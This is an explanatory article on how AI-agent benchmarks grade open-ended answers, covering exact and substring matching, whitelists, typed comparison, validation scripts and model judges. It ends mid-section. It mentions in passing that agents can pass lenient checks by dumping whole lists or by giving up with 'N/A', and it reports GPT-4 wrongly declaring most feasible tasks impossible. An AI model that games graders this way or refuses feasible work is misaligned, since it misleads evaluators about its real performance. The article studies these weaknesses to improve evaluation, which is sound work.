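# Grading open-ended answers from AI agents: string matching, whitelists and judged answers

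## What makes an agent's answer easy or hard to grade

An AI agent is a language model that takes several steps with tools, such as a web browser or a database, before it answers. Developers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. Many of these tasks end with the agent writing free text, which might be a name, a price, a list or a paragraph of advice. A grader then decides whether the text is right. The grader may be a program that compares strings of characters, a second language model or a person, and benchmark builders disagree about which to use. Much of this disagreement arises because questions vary widely in how much they leave the grader to decide.

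The owner of an online shop asks an agent which customer has cancelled the most orders, and the agent replies "Samantha Jones". The owner then asks for the main complaints about a product, and the agent writes a paragraph. Both requests come from WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working replicas of websites. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) recorded the customer's name as the reference answer, and a program gives the point only to a reply identical to it. The complaints question has no such reference. *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, the software company ServiceNow's documentation for a revised version of the benchmark, classes that question as subjective summarisation and replaces it with a request for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check those titles, but the owner gets a list of titles instead of a summary of complaints, and misses any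 complaint made in a four-star review.

### The set of correct answers

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines grading as deciding whether an agent's reply R to a question Q belongs to A(Q), the set of all finite-length texts that correctly answer Q. If A(Q) has exactly one member, grading requires no judgment, because a program can compare R with that member character by character.

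If each string counts as a separate answer, hardly any question has a set that small. "Samantha Jones", "samantha jones" and "The customer is Samantha Jones." are three different strings. It is more useful to group the members of A(Q) by meaning and count the groups. A question then has a uniquely determined answer when every member of its set means the same thing. Chandak and colleagues count this way in their experiments, so paraphrases don't make an answer any less unique. The reference answer is whichever string from the set the test's makers happened to write down.

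Three separate difficulties can now get between a grader and the right verdict.

An answer is harder to grade when it can be worded in many ways. One task from Zhou and colleagues asks for the walking time between two places in Pittsburgh. The reference answer is "2h58min", but an agent could also write "2 hour 58 minutes" or "2:58". Normalisation resolves some of these mismatches by removing differences in form, such as capitals, punctuation or number format, before the comparison. Rules can handle many mathematical answers because software can often test whether two expressions are equal, even though every quantity can be written in infinitely many ways. Ordinary prose is harder because nobody can list every paraphrase of a sentence in advance, so many benchmarks now give a language model the reference answer and ask it whether the reply means the same thing.

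Answers are also hard to grade when a task has more than one correct answer. Suppose the task is to find a vegetarian lasagna recipe with zucchini and at least four stars. The reference answer names one recipe, and the agent returns another that also qualifies. Even a grader that recognizes every paraphrase will reject the agent's answer if it only compares it with the reference, because the two recipes are different.

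The remaining difficulty with the complaints request is that it has no fixed answer. Chandak and colleagues assume that the truth of a reply can be determined, which makes A(Q) a well-defined set. This assumption holds less well for descriptive answers, such as summaries, comparisons and recommendations. Two careful readers may agree on what the reviews say but disagree about whether a paragraph that leaves out slow delivery is still a correct account of the main complaints. A longer list of accepted strings would not help them, because they disagree about what belongs in a good summary.

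The phrasing of a request is a poor guide to which difficulty its answer poses for grading. The reference answer for WebArena's walking-time task contains only two durations, 2 hours 58 minutes on foot and 21 minutes by car, although the task is worded as a comparison of walking with driving and sounds as if it calls for a descriptive answer.

### Objective does not mean unique

A question is objective if there is a fact of the matter about whether each candidate answer is correct, and unique if only one answer is correct, however it is worded. "Name a direct flight to Lisbon for under 200 dollars" is objective, because anyone can look up whether a flight is direct and what it costs. But it is not unique, because twenty flights may qualify on a given day. A benchmark that records only one flight number as the reference would then mark the other nineteen correct answers wrong.

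Chandak and colleagues give a clearer example from mathematics, in which the task is to produce a graph (a network of points joined by lines) that contains a closed loop. Finding a loop in a submitted graph is simple. Deciding whether that graph has the same structure as a reference graph can take far more computation, and it is the wrong test because many graphs with different structures contain loops.

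People who want questions with unique answers have to design them that way. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, generate a fictional company, serve its records to an agent through simulated business software, and ask questions about it. Among other conditions, they require every answer to be unique and exact. An answer is unique if the data allows only one under the rule that the question relies on. It is exact if it consists of a few short fields, such as a figure, a date or a name. One question asks what service credit a customer, Dovewood Analytics, is owed on its current contract. The right answer is 15 percent, starting in December 2023 and covering 10 months. This answer is unique only because Dovewood has exactly one contract. A second contract would make the question ambiguous, even though the records would be just as factual. The question also specifies the three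 fields and the date format, which leaves little room for variation in wording. A question can meet one condition without meeting the other, as "Give the number of any urgent ticket" would have exact answers but no unique one.

Inside a generated company, code can confirm that no second contract exists. On the open web or in a large archive, it is hard to establish that nothing else fits. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapted questions from four existing datasets to a fixed collection of 553 million documents. A language-model auditor searched for rival answers to each question. For every plausible rival, it had to show from documents either that the rival met all the constraints or that it failed at least one. A search that found nothing did not count as evidence either way, so an unresolved rival blocked the question. Further agents then searched for rivals again and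 checked the evidence, and a person reviewed the result. For questions whose answer is a whole set, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues still call completeness based on such searches a best-effort judgment. Of the 423 questions they released, they left 243 unchanged, narrowed 92 and changed the answer of 23. Some of those edits will have been made because documents were missing, not because there were rival answers, so the counts only loosely indicate how often the original questions were ambiguous.

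Other audits support this. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) describes a method for generating difficult search questions, and human annotators checked samples of its output for plausible alternative answers. Among questions that had initially gone unsolved, 72% had a unique answer before refinement and 90% afterwards, so one refined question in ten still had an apparent rival answer. Chandak and colleagues took two well-known multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, removed the choices, and kept only the questions that human annotators found specific enough to have a single right answer. This eliminated more than half of the questions, and the rest were skewed towards science and engineering. Restricting a benchmark to questions with unique answers therefore makes it easier to grade partly by changing the mix of subjects it covers.

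### Golden and possible answers in WebVoyager

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for web agents, has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. Each task has a reference answer labelled "golden" or "possible". A golden answer is meant to cover every acceptable reply and to stay correct for a while. A possible answer is correct, but others may be too. Only 22.3% of the tasks, about 143, have golden answers.

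He and colleagues give three reasons for marking an answer as merely possible. Some tasks were open-ended, such as summaries. Some had so many right answers that a full list was impractical, so the annotators wrote a partial one. Others asked for real-time information, such as the price of a flight, which might change after the annotators recorded it. The remaining 77.7% therefore includes questions as factual as any in the golden group, as well as those with descriptive answers. Because most of the tasks lacked a stable, complete answer list, He and colleagues relied mainly on people to judge from the agent's screenshots and actions whether it had succeeded.

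Real-time questions complicate these three kinds of difficulty because the set of correct answers depends on when the question is asked. A particular ticket may have a single price at noon and a different one at one o'clock, so the reference answer becomes outdated.

Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, had two annotators review all 643 tasks in the WebVoyager benchmark. More than 75 contained hard-coded dates, many of which had passed. One task asked for locksmiths "open now", so the correct answer depended on the time of day. Another told the agent to book a highly rated hotel near the Louvre, although the task's makers only wanted it to find one. Akkil and colleagues rewrote the collection as 535 tasks that name the website, generate future dates automatically and include explicit success criteria. Their annotators agreed 95.9% of the time on the new tasks.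 OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, succeeded on 68.6% of them, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original WebVoyager. Both the tasks and the rules had changed, so the gap cannot be attributed to grading alone.

Even after the rewriting, a task can have more than one acceptable answer. The lasagna task now specifies the recipe site, but many recipes on that site may still satisfy it. Clear wording helps people agree on which answers to accept, but it doesn't necessarily reduce their number.

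### The TREC question-answering track

Evaluators graded different kinds of question differently before language-model agents existed. TREC is a workshop series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where research groups test their text-retrieval systems on a common problem set. It added a question-answering track in 1999. By 2003, according to NIST's *Overview* of that year's track, the organisers tagged every question in the main task as a factoid, list or definition question and scored each type separately.

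A factoid question, such as "How many calories are there in a Big Mac?", has a short factual answer. Human assessors judged systems' replies to such questions, and Ken Litkowski, a contributor, later turned the accepted replies into answer patterns, which are available on NIST's *2003 QA Main Task* page. A pattern is a template that matches a family of strings, so a program can apply it to new replies without an assessor. It is a precursor of the whitelist, a list of strings any of which counts as right. Because the patterns come from answers that systems had already given, they can miss correct answers that no earlier system gave.

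List questions, such as a request for the names of chewing gums, have several right items, and a good reply should contain all of them. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, explains how the assessors built the answer set: they pooled the correct items from every system's reply and added those they had found themselves. For 55 questions this gave 8.8 items on average, with a range from 2 to 41. The score then combined two fractions. If S is the number of known items, N the number a system returned, and D the number of correct, distinct items among those, then precision is D/N, recall is D/S, and the score is

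F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a question has nine known items and a system returns six items, five of them correct and distinct, the system's precision is 5/6, its recall is 5/9 and its F score is 0.67.

Definition questions, such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?", are closer to the shop owner's request for complaints. In a pilot study for the track, Voorhees (*Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, 2003) argued that short factual questions can be graded simply right or wrong, but definitions need partial credit. An assessor first read all the systems' replies and listed "nuggets", facts that can be marked as present or absent in a reply. The assessor then marked the nuggets that a good definition must contain as vital, and checked each reply for every nugget on the list. Reeve had six nuggets, three of them vital: that he was an actor, his accident, and his treatment.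 One system's reply contained two vital nuggets, for a recall of 2/3, and one non-vital nugget, which didn't count toward recall.

Precision was harder to measure because assessors could not count every fact in a reply such as "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". Voorhees used length instead. Each nugget found, vital or not, added 100 characters to the reply's allowance, and a reply that exceeded its allowance lost marks. Similar methods are still used, such as in *HeurekaBench* (2026), where a model judge splits both the reference and the reply into atomic facts.

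Human assessors disagreed even about answers to factoid questions. Voorhees's *Evaluating the Evaluation* (2003) examined the 2002 track, in which three assessors independently judged each of 15,948 replies as right, inexact, unsupported by the cited document, or wrong. They disagreed on 1,886 replies, or 11.8%. That rate is low because most replies were plainly wrong. Only 3,725 received a verdict other than "wrong" from at least one assessor, and the three disagreed on half of those. For example, when asked whom Tom Cruise was married to, a system might answer "Kidman". Some assessors accepted this, while others wanted "Nicole Kidman". About a third of the disagreements were of this sort, between "right" and "inexact", so the assessors often disagreed about how much of the answer a reply must contain.

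*Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000) had already described such cases in the track's first year as "legitimate differences of opinions". Even a single assessor was not perfectly consistent. In 2004 some groups submitted two runs with identical answers to the list questions. NIST tried to have the same person judge every run, but one such pair received different marks on seven questions.

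The disagreements had little effect on how the systems compared. When Voorhees ranked the 2002 systems using one assessor's verdicts at a time, the rankings stayed close to the official one, and nearly all the swaps were between systems with very similar scores. So a grader can be unreliable about individual answers and still put systems in roughly the right order.

### False rejections, false acceptances and agreement beyond chance

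A grader can make two kinds of error. A false rejection is a right answer, one in A(Q), marked wrong, and a false acceptance is a wrong answer marked right. Counting these errors requires the true verdicts, which in practice nearly always come from people, who can disagree, as the TREC assessors did.

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) tests agents on web questions that ask for several related facts at once. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges the replies. To check the judge, human annotators marked 50 replies using the same reference answers as the model.

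| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Judge: incorrect | 1 | 42 | 43 |
| Total | 7 | 43 | 50 |

The judge and the humans agree on 48 of the 50 replies (96%), both accepting 6 and both rejecting 42. If the human verdicts are taken as correct, the judge wrongly accepts 1 of the 43 wrong answers (about 2%) and wrongly rejects 1 of the 7 right answers (about 14%).

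The trouble with 96% is that most of the replies were wrong. A judge that marked everything incorrect without reading it would have agreed with the humans on 43 of the 50, or 86%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, corrects for this. Write p₀ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected if the two graders gave their verdicts independently, each keeping to their own overall rate of "correct" and "incorrect". Then

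κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here both the judge and the humans said "correct" 7 times out of 50. By luck alone they would both say "correct" with probability 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.0196, and both "incorrect" with probability 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.7396. The sum, pₑ, is 0.7592, so

κ = (0.96 − 0.7592) / (1 − 0.7592) = 0.2008 / 0.2408 ≈ 0.83.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The judge that marks everything incorrect has a kappa of exactly 0, even though its raw agreement is 86%. Some studies instead report Scott's pi, which is calculated the same way except that it pools the two graders' rates before computing the expected agreement. The rates are equal in this table, so pi is also 0.83.

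Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the grader. If half of the 50 replies had been right, with 24 agreements on right answers, 24 on wrong ones and the same two errors, raw agreement would still be 96% but kappa would be 0.92. When one kind of answer is rare, a single error can also change kappa a lot. If the judge had rejected one more of the seven right answers, kappa would have fallen from 0.83 to about 0.73.

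The choice of questions matters too. A manual check of this benchmark's candidate questions filtered out defects that included "subjective or non-deterministic answers". The kappa of 0.83 is therefore evidence about a judge that is given a reference answer to a question with a settled answer, and it would be a mistake to apply it to the paragraph about product complaints.

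## The case for string checks and whitelists

To avoid disputes over answers, several agent benchmarks use only questions written to have one short answer. A program called a string check compares the agent's reply with the reference answer or a whitelist of accepted answers. It tests whether the whole reply matches (exact match) or whether an accepted string appears anywhere in the reply (substring match).

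*TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, argues that string checks are cheap, exactly reproducible and independent of any commercial model. A model judge usually generates its output partly at random, so it can pass a reply once and fail the same reply the next time. The company that runs the model may also change or withdraw it.

String checks save relatively little in a one-off evaluation, where most of the money goes on running the agent. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) spent $4,346 on 4,680 attempts at questions about company-style databases, or about 93 cents an attempt. A judge that read only the final answers would probably have added little to that. The saving matters more in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error and every trial needs a score. *TimeWarp* recommends string checks there too.

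*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for AI assistants, raises different concerns about using models as judges. Evaluators tend to pick a judge stronger than the model under test, so they have no such judge for the strongest model. Judges can also have biases that are hard to notice, such as favouring whichever option comes first. Human graders avoid some of these problems but struggle as the outputs get longer and more specialised. The lack of a stronger judge matters most when the judge must work out the answer itself. A judge that has the reference answer has an easier job, and *GAIA* concedes, in discussing how to grade an agent's reasoning, that verifying an answer is often faster than deriving it.

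### GAIA's single correct answer

GAIA has 466 questions, many of which require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. Mialon and colleagues wanted questions that take many steps to answer and almost no effort to check. For one question, the agent has to find how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne patients, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The answer is 90. A harder question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who looks smaller, find out which astronaut group that person belonged to, and name the member of the group who spent the least time in space, with the number of minutes. An agent is very unlikely to guess the answer, "White; 5876", whereas on a multiple-choice test it can pick the right letter despite faulty reasoning.

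Most of the work went into making sure that each question had only one correct answer. After an annotator had written and answered a question, two others answered it independently, and the question passed if all three agreed. Mialon and colleagues found that 68% of the questions were fine as first written, and they corrected or removed the rest. A typical faulty question relied on a web page without specifying which version to use. They estimate two hours of annotator time per question, or more than 900 hours for the whole set. String checking therefore moves the labour of grading to the start. Mialon and colleagues think this is worthwhile because the amount of work is fixed, and probably small compared with the harm done by many untrustworthy evaluations.

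Under GAIA's standard prompt, the agent must end with the words "FINAL ANSWER" and then a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. Unless the question specifies otherwise, numbers should have no commas or units, and strings should have no articles or abbreviations. A program then normalises the reply and tests whether it equals the reference answer, which GAIA calls a "quasi exact match". In the scoring code published by Hugging Face, which hosts GAIA's leaderboard, the normalisation depends on the reference answer.

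If the reference is a number, the program deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the reply, converts what is left into a number and checks whether it equals the reference. GPT-4 answered a question about a restaurant chain's food sales with "$89706.00", which passed against the reference 89706.00. For the clinical trial, "90.0" would pass. "Ninety" and "90 participants" would fail, because the program cannot convert either into a number. The program does not allow for rounding, so the question has to state how many decimal places to give.

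If the reference is not a number and contains a comma or semicolon, the program treats it as a list. It splits both texts at every comma and semicolon, rejects the reply if the two lists differ in length, and otherwise compares them item by item in order. It compares numbers as before. For strings, it ignores capitalization and spaces but keeps punctuation. "white, 5876" would pass as an answer to the astronaut question, but "5876; White" would fail because the items are in the wrong order. "White; 5,876" would also fail, because the comma inside the number creates a third item. The prompt's ban on commas in numbers prevents this.

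Any other reference answer is treated as a plain string. The program removes all spaces and punctuation from both texts, converts them to lower case and compares them. According to a comment in the code, spaces are removed so that "sea gull" matches "seagull". But "the seagull" would not match "seagull", nor would "St. Petersburg" match "Saint Petersburg". GAIA has no whitelist of alternative names and doesn't accept substring matches, so it relies on the agent to follow the prompt. Mialon and colleagues report that models at the level of GPT-4 do this easily.

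In 2023, GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% of GAIA's questions correctly, compared with 92% for the human annotators. By July 2026, the top entry on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* had reached 93.36%, with 97.85% on the easiest of three levels and 87.76% on the hardest. *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), by the entry's developers, gives the overall score as 281 of 301 questions. The answers to those questions are private, and Hugging Face has closed its leaderboard for the public questions because it was no longer informative. The top entry missed only 20 questions, so a few faulty reference answers or wrongly rejected responses could change the order of the leading agents.

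A repeatable grader makes it easier to see where differences in scores come from. Princeton HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* is a separate leaderboard on 165 public questions, mostly for models from 2025. Its entries built on Claude Opus 4 range from 30.3% to 64.9%. Inconsistent grading cannot explain this spread, which must come mostly from the programs and settings around the model, along with some luck, since each entry is a single run.

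GAIA's scorer checks only the final answer. An agent that reaches the correct answer of 90 by misreading the wrong trial gets the same credit as one that found the right page. Mialon and colleagues also admit that some questions sound unnatural because of all the detail needed to rule out other answers. A real user would ask something vaguer, and a useful assistant would cite its sources or choose the most trustworthy one. Mialon and colleagues left out both behaviours because they are difficult to grade factually.

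### WebArena's three grading functions

Zhou and colleagues designed WebArena's tasks to resemble ordinary requests on working websites and wrote three functions to grade text replies. The strictest, exact_match, requires the reply to be identical to the reference, such as the customer name "Samantha Jones".

The second, must_include, accepts any reply that contains the reference. It suits unordered lists and answers in which a few key facts matter more than the wording. In one task, the agent has to find the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number, and its reply must include both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com". The check ignores the rest of the reply, so the agent can phrase its answer in any way, but a reply containing the shop's entire customer list would also pass.

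The third function, fuzzy_match, is a model judge. GPT-4 receives the question, the reference and the reply, with a request to help a teacher grade a student's answer. The reply gets the point only if the verdict is "correct", not "partially correct". Zhou and colleagues use this function for the walking and driving times, where the reply must give the right duration for each way of travelling. They checked 40 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 39.

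The same work also offers some support for string checks. Of the 82 tasks that needed GPT-4, 49 had a date or a duration as the answer, so the model only had to reconcile formats. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 900 date examples and 900 duration examples, using a program to generate different forms of the same answer, and it made no mistakes. But if a program can generate these variants, a program can usually recognise them too. The case for using a model is stronger for the other 33 tasks.

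The judge also ties the benchmark to a particular model. Zhou and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of more tedious web tasks, keeps all three functions but runs fuzzy_match on GPT-4o, so the same function name refers to a different grader in each benchmark.

A string check can be too lenient even when it requires a precise string. WebArena includes some impossible tasks, such as finding a contact number that the shop's website doesn't give, for which the expected answer is "N/A". When the prompt told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it succeeded on 78% of the impossible tasks but also declared 55% of the feasible ones impossible. Some of its correct "N/A" answers may have come from giving up early, which a string check can't detect.

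### Typed comparison in WebArena Verified

ServiceNow's revised version of the benchmark removes the model judge and still addresses several of these weaknesses. The 2025 paper *WebArena Verified* describes an audit of all 812 tasks, in which the team repaired faulty evaluations and clarified ambiguous instructions. The team also replaced substring matching with typed comparison. Each answer has a type, such as a date, an amount of money or a web address, and the program converts the reply and the reference into a standard form for that type before comparing them. Some open questions had no answer that fit a type, so the team rewrote them as closed questions.

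This kind of comparison works only if the program can tell which part of a reply is the date and which is the amount. The agent therefore has to return labelled data instead of a sentence. Task 107, for example, asks for the number of successful orders in each month from May to December 2022. ServiceNow put the required format into the task itself: a list of objects, each with a "month" field and a "count" field. A complete reply has this shape, with dots in place of the counts and the middle months:

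```
{
  "task_type": "RETRIEVE",
  "status": "SUCCESS",
  "retrieved_data": [
    {"month": "May", "count": ...},
    {"month": "June", "count": ...},
    ...
    {"month": "December", "count": ...}
  ],
  "error_details": null
}
```

ServiceNow's guide to the software, *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, includes a sample result for task 108, which asks the same question about January to May 2023. The agent's reply mixes "Jan" and "Feb" with "March", "April" and "May", and gives counts of 12, 7, 5, 9 and 5. The program converts the months to "january", "february" and so on, and the reply then matches the reference. An exact match on the raw text would have rejected the reply because of the abbreviations. A substring match might have accepted a reply with the right counts attached to the wrong months, because it would only have checked that each number appeared somewhere.

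The other fields guard against false acceptances. The agent must state in "task_type" whether it retrieved data, changed something or only navigated to a page. ServiceNow gives the example of an agent that misunderstands a retrieval task and only opens the right page. The original WebArena would pass this agent because it checked only the page, but the new version fails it. The "status" field replaces the catch-all "N/A" with specific codes, such as one for missing information and another for denied permission, so an agent that gives up now has to choose the right reason.

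The software also records the agent's network traffic, so researchers can grade an old run again without rebuilding the websites. Each result includes a checksum (a short fingerprint) of the grading code and the task set, so researchers can tell whether two scores came from the same test.

*WebArena Verified* reports that the revision reduced false rejections by about 11% on the one baseline agent tested. The revision changed the task wording, evaluations and comparison rules together, so this figure can't be credited to typed comparison alone. A repeatable grader also doesn't guarantee that the material a task depends on will stay available. *Web$hell* (2026), a recent study of how agents access the web, used the revised grader on only 789 of the 812 tasks because the other 23 depended on a copy of Wikipedia that the researchers could not download.

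### Validation scripts for free-text replies

As an alternative to labelled data, Ma and colleagues let agents reply in free text and wrote a validation script to check the replies to each question. Their Data Agent Benchmark (DAB) has 104 questions on 17 datasets, and every question requires information from more than one database. The script first normalises the reply by trimming spaces and converting it to lower case. The next step depends on the kind of answer.

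For a number, the script looks for a value within a set tolerance of the correct one. For a single item, such as a book title, it looks for the title anywhere in the reply. For names with more than one valid form, Ma and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Their example is an investment fund that can be written with or without its ticker symbol, as "Vanguard S&P 500 ETF VOO" or "Vanguard S&P 500 ETF". If the reference is the longer name, which has 24 characters, leaving out the symbol and the space before it takes four edits. The scripts allow differences of up to about 20% of the answer's length on average, or 4.8 edits here, so the shorter name passes. But the distance doesn't measure meaning, so a reply with "400" in place of "500", only one edit away, would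 also pass at the same threshold.

For a set, such as a list of titles, the script requires every member to appear somewhere in the reply. For a dictionary that pairs keys with values, such as book titles with their average ratings, it requires every key to appear and each value to appear within a certain distance of its key. This distance limit is a rough substitute for the labels in WebArena Verified, and makes it harder for a reply to pass with the right ratings next to the wrong books.

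Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation is that a reply passes if it contains the complete correct answer, even if it also contains wrong information. An agent asked which English-language books in a category have a perfect average rating could pass by listing every book in the category. In the terms of the TREC list questions, passing requires full recall, but precision is not measured. Ma and colleagues accepted this because catching extra errors would require a person or a model judge, and the grading would then no longer be scalable or deterministic.

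String checks can close part of this gap. *TimeWarp* has a must_exclude function that fails a reply if it contains certain wrong strings, but this works only for mistakes that somebody has anticipated. *TimeWarp* also matches only whole words, so "10" does not match inside "100". One of the agents tested on DAB matched part of a word by mistake in its own code, when it searched medical records for "MALE" and also matched "FEMALE".

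Writing scripts like these takes care. Two authors wrote each DAB question together with its answer and script, and two authors independently reviewed every dataset, solved every question and tested every script. When they disagreed about a script, it was usually because the script had missed a valid format, so they extended it. They left out questions such as "why are my sales going down?" because these have no single stable answer. The remaining questions were still hard. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, succeeded on 57% of first attempts, and no agent solved any of the patent questions.

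### Conditions for an exact answer in Era by Eon

Era by Eon goes further in designing questions around the grader. Its company is fictional, so code can compute the answers from the company's records, and nobody has to write them by hand. Gruenbaum and colleagues also set four conditions for each question in their hidden-knowledge set, where the answer depends on a fact that no question or document states. The answer must be unique, be exact, rest on evidence that the agent can reach through the company's simulated software, and differ from the obvious answer.

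Requiring reachable evidence protects agents from being marked wrong on questions they could not have answered. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat et al., 2026), an earlier paper on the same project, describes a question that linked recorded calls to customers through an internal identifier. The computed answer was correct, but the call software never displayed the identifier, so no agent could have followed the link. An audit caught the problem by reading each fact back through the same interfaces the agent uses.

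A string check looks only at the final answer, but making sure the obvious answer is wrong compensates for this. In the question about the service credit owed to Dovewood Analytics, the contract record shows a credit of zero, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points for each month in which the customer had opened an urgent support ticket, up to a maximum of 15. There were four such months, so the credit reaches the 15 percent maximum. If the contract had also shown 15, an agent that read only the contract would have scored as well on that value as one that found the call.

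The earlier paper tests for similar shortcuts in the company's internal databases. Gruenbaum and colleagues run programs that skip part of the work on each question, including one that drops a condition and another that reads only one of the tables needed. If one of these programs gets the exact answer, they flag the question so they can change its data or replace it.

The question writers check for ties. If a question asks for the three customers with the most tickets, and two customers tie for third place, a grader with one recorded answer will reject an equally correct reply that names the other customer. For questions that combine several systems, the writers therefore state a tie-breaking rule in the question, and they drop the question for any company whose data still leaves a tie. Each answer has a comparison mode: a single value, a set, an ordered sequence, a mapping from keys to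 values, or a statement that the data doesn't contain the answer. Fractions have a tolerance because two correct calculations can differ in the last decimal place.

The agent returns the Dovewood answer in three fields named credit_pct, effective_month and months_covered, and all three must equal the computed values. A reply with the right percentage and starting month but nine months covered instead of ten scores zero. The best agent got 18 of its 24 attempts right.

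Computed answers also require fewer annotator hours than Mialon and colleagues needed. When Gruenbaum and colleagues changed the random seed that generates the company, the same template produced a question about another customer, Swinburn Holdings, with a credit lasting 13 months, and no annotator had to check it. But the method works only where code controls all the data, which isn't the case for GAIA's questions about the real web.

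### Building and testing a whitelist

The order counts from task 108 can serve to show how the different string checks behave on free text. Suppose the question is: "In which month from January to May 2023 did the shop have the most successful orders?" The answer is January, with 12 orders, and April comes second with 9. (A question about the fewest orders would have no unique answer, because March and May tie at 5.)

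A whitelist for this question might contain six strings: "January 2023", "January", "Jan 2023", "Jan", "2023-01" and "01/2023". A bare "01" could also mean the month, but it is too risky because a substring match would find it in "2023-04-01", a date in April.

Exact match accepts a reply only if it is identical to one of the six strings. Normalised match first converts the reply and the whitelist to lower case, replaces punctuation with spaces and removes surplus spaces. Substring match does the same normalisation and then looks for any of the six strings, as whole words, anywhere in the reply. Here are the verdicts on six invented replies:

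| Reply | Correct? | Exact match | Normalised match | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| january 2023. | Yes | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| January, with 12 orders | Yes | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| The first month of 2023 | Yes | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| April, just ahead of January | No | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| April | No | Reject | Reject | Reject |

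Exact match wrongly rejects three of the four right answers, and normalised match wrongly rejects two. Substring match rejects only one, but it also accepts a wrong answer, because "January" appears in a reply that names April. Six invented replies can't show how common each error is on real replies, but researchers have measured that separately.

A longer whitelist would fix some of these errors. Adding "the first month of 2023" would make both normalised and substring matching accept the fourth reply, but someone has to anticipate that wording. The third reply is harder for normalised matching, because "January, with 12 successful orders" and "January (12)" would each need their own entry. No whitelist entry can make substring matching reject the fifth reply. That would take another rule, such as failing any reply that names a second month, but this rule would also reject the correct answer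 "January, ahead of April".

Most of these difficulties disappear if the question asks for the month in the form YYYY-MM and nothing else, as Era by Eon does for the start of the service credit. The whitelist then shrinks to "2023-01", and exact match is enough. An agent that replies "January 2023" has found the right month but still fails, so the score also measures whether the agent follows formatting instructions. ServiceNow's developers consider this a minor drawback because current models rarely have trouble producing valid structured output.

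## The case for a model that compares the answer with a reference

An agent that gives the shop's busiest month as "the first month of 2023" is right, but all three string checks in the example above reject the answer. Benchmark builders can demand a stricter format, or they can keep the question, which has one right answer, and change the grader. In reference matching, a language model receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's reply, and decides only whether the reply means the same as the reference. Chandak and colleagues, who call this answer matching, make a detailed case for it.

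Like GAIA, this approach requires somebody to establish the single right answer in advance. It differs in the last step, where a model compares the reply with that answer. The model can recognize that "90 participants" means 90 and that "April, just ahead of January" names April, without anyone having to list those replies beforehand.

### A comparison prompt, field by field

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is a benchmark of 335 questions for search agents, each of which depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before its construction. Its grading prompt descends from those of two earlier benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) and BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find on the web). The judge is GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and it fills in four fields in order:

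1. **extracted_final_answer**: the exact final answer in the reply, or "None" if the reply doesn't contain one.
2. **reasoning**: whether any difference between the extracted answer and the reference is meaningful. The prompt forbids the judge to solve the problem or to argue for some other answer.
3. **correct**: "yes" if the two match, or if a number is within a small margin of error, and "no" if there is any inconsistency or ambiguity.
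4. **confidence**: the percentage the agent gave for its own confidence, or 100 if it gave none. This has no bearing on the mark.

One question asks for the name of a software product with a security flaw, and the reference is "WorkTime". Suppose an agent describes its search at length and concludes that the product is WorkTime, from a Canadian vendor. The judge extracts "WorkTime", finds no meaningful difference from the reference and writes "yes". A substring match would pass even a reply that named a different product and mentioned WorkTime only as a candidate the agent had ruled out. The extraction step guards against this error because the judge must identify the agent's final answer before comparing it with the reference.

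The ban on solving the problem is meant to stop the judge from replacing the reference with its own answer. That answer would very likely be wrong, since every model that *LiveBrowseComp* tested without search tools got fewer than 2% of these questions right.

A program still has to read the judge's output, and that step can also introduce mistakes. According to the published description, the program counts output beginning with "A" as correct and "B" as incorrect, and marks the reply wrong after five failed attempts to read a verdict. But the prompt calls for "yes" or "no" in the third field, so code that followed this description would mark nearly every reply wrong. The reported scores run from 28% to 43%, so the sentence about "A" and "B" is probably left over from a different prompt.

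The wording of the prompt also determines what counts as a match. Chandak and colleagues instruct the judge to accept a reply that is more specific than the reference, such as "Labrador" for "dog", but to reject one that leaves out anything in the reference. For numbers, the difference divided by the mean of the two values must be below 1%, so with a reference of 200, a reply of 201.5 passes and 203 fails. *LiveBrowseComp* leaves the size of the margin to the judge.

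Small changes in wording seem to matter less than rules like these. In *SanSi* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded 500 answers a second time under a reworded instruction that put the answer before the question. It made the same decision about whether the answer was correct in 98% of cases.

### Judging with and without the reference

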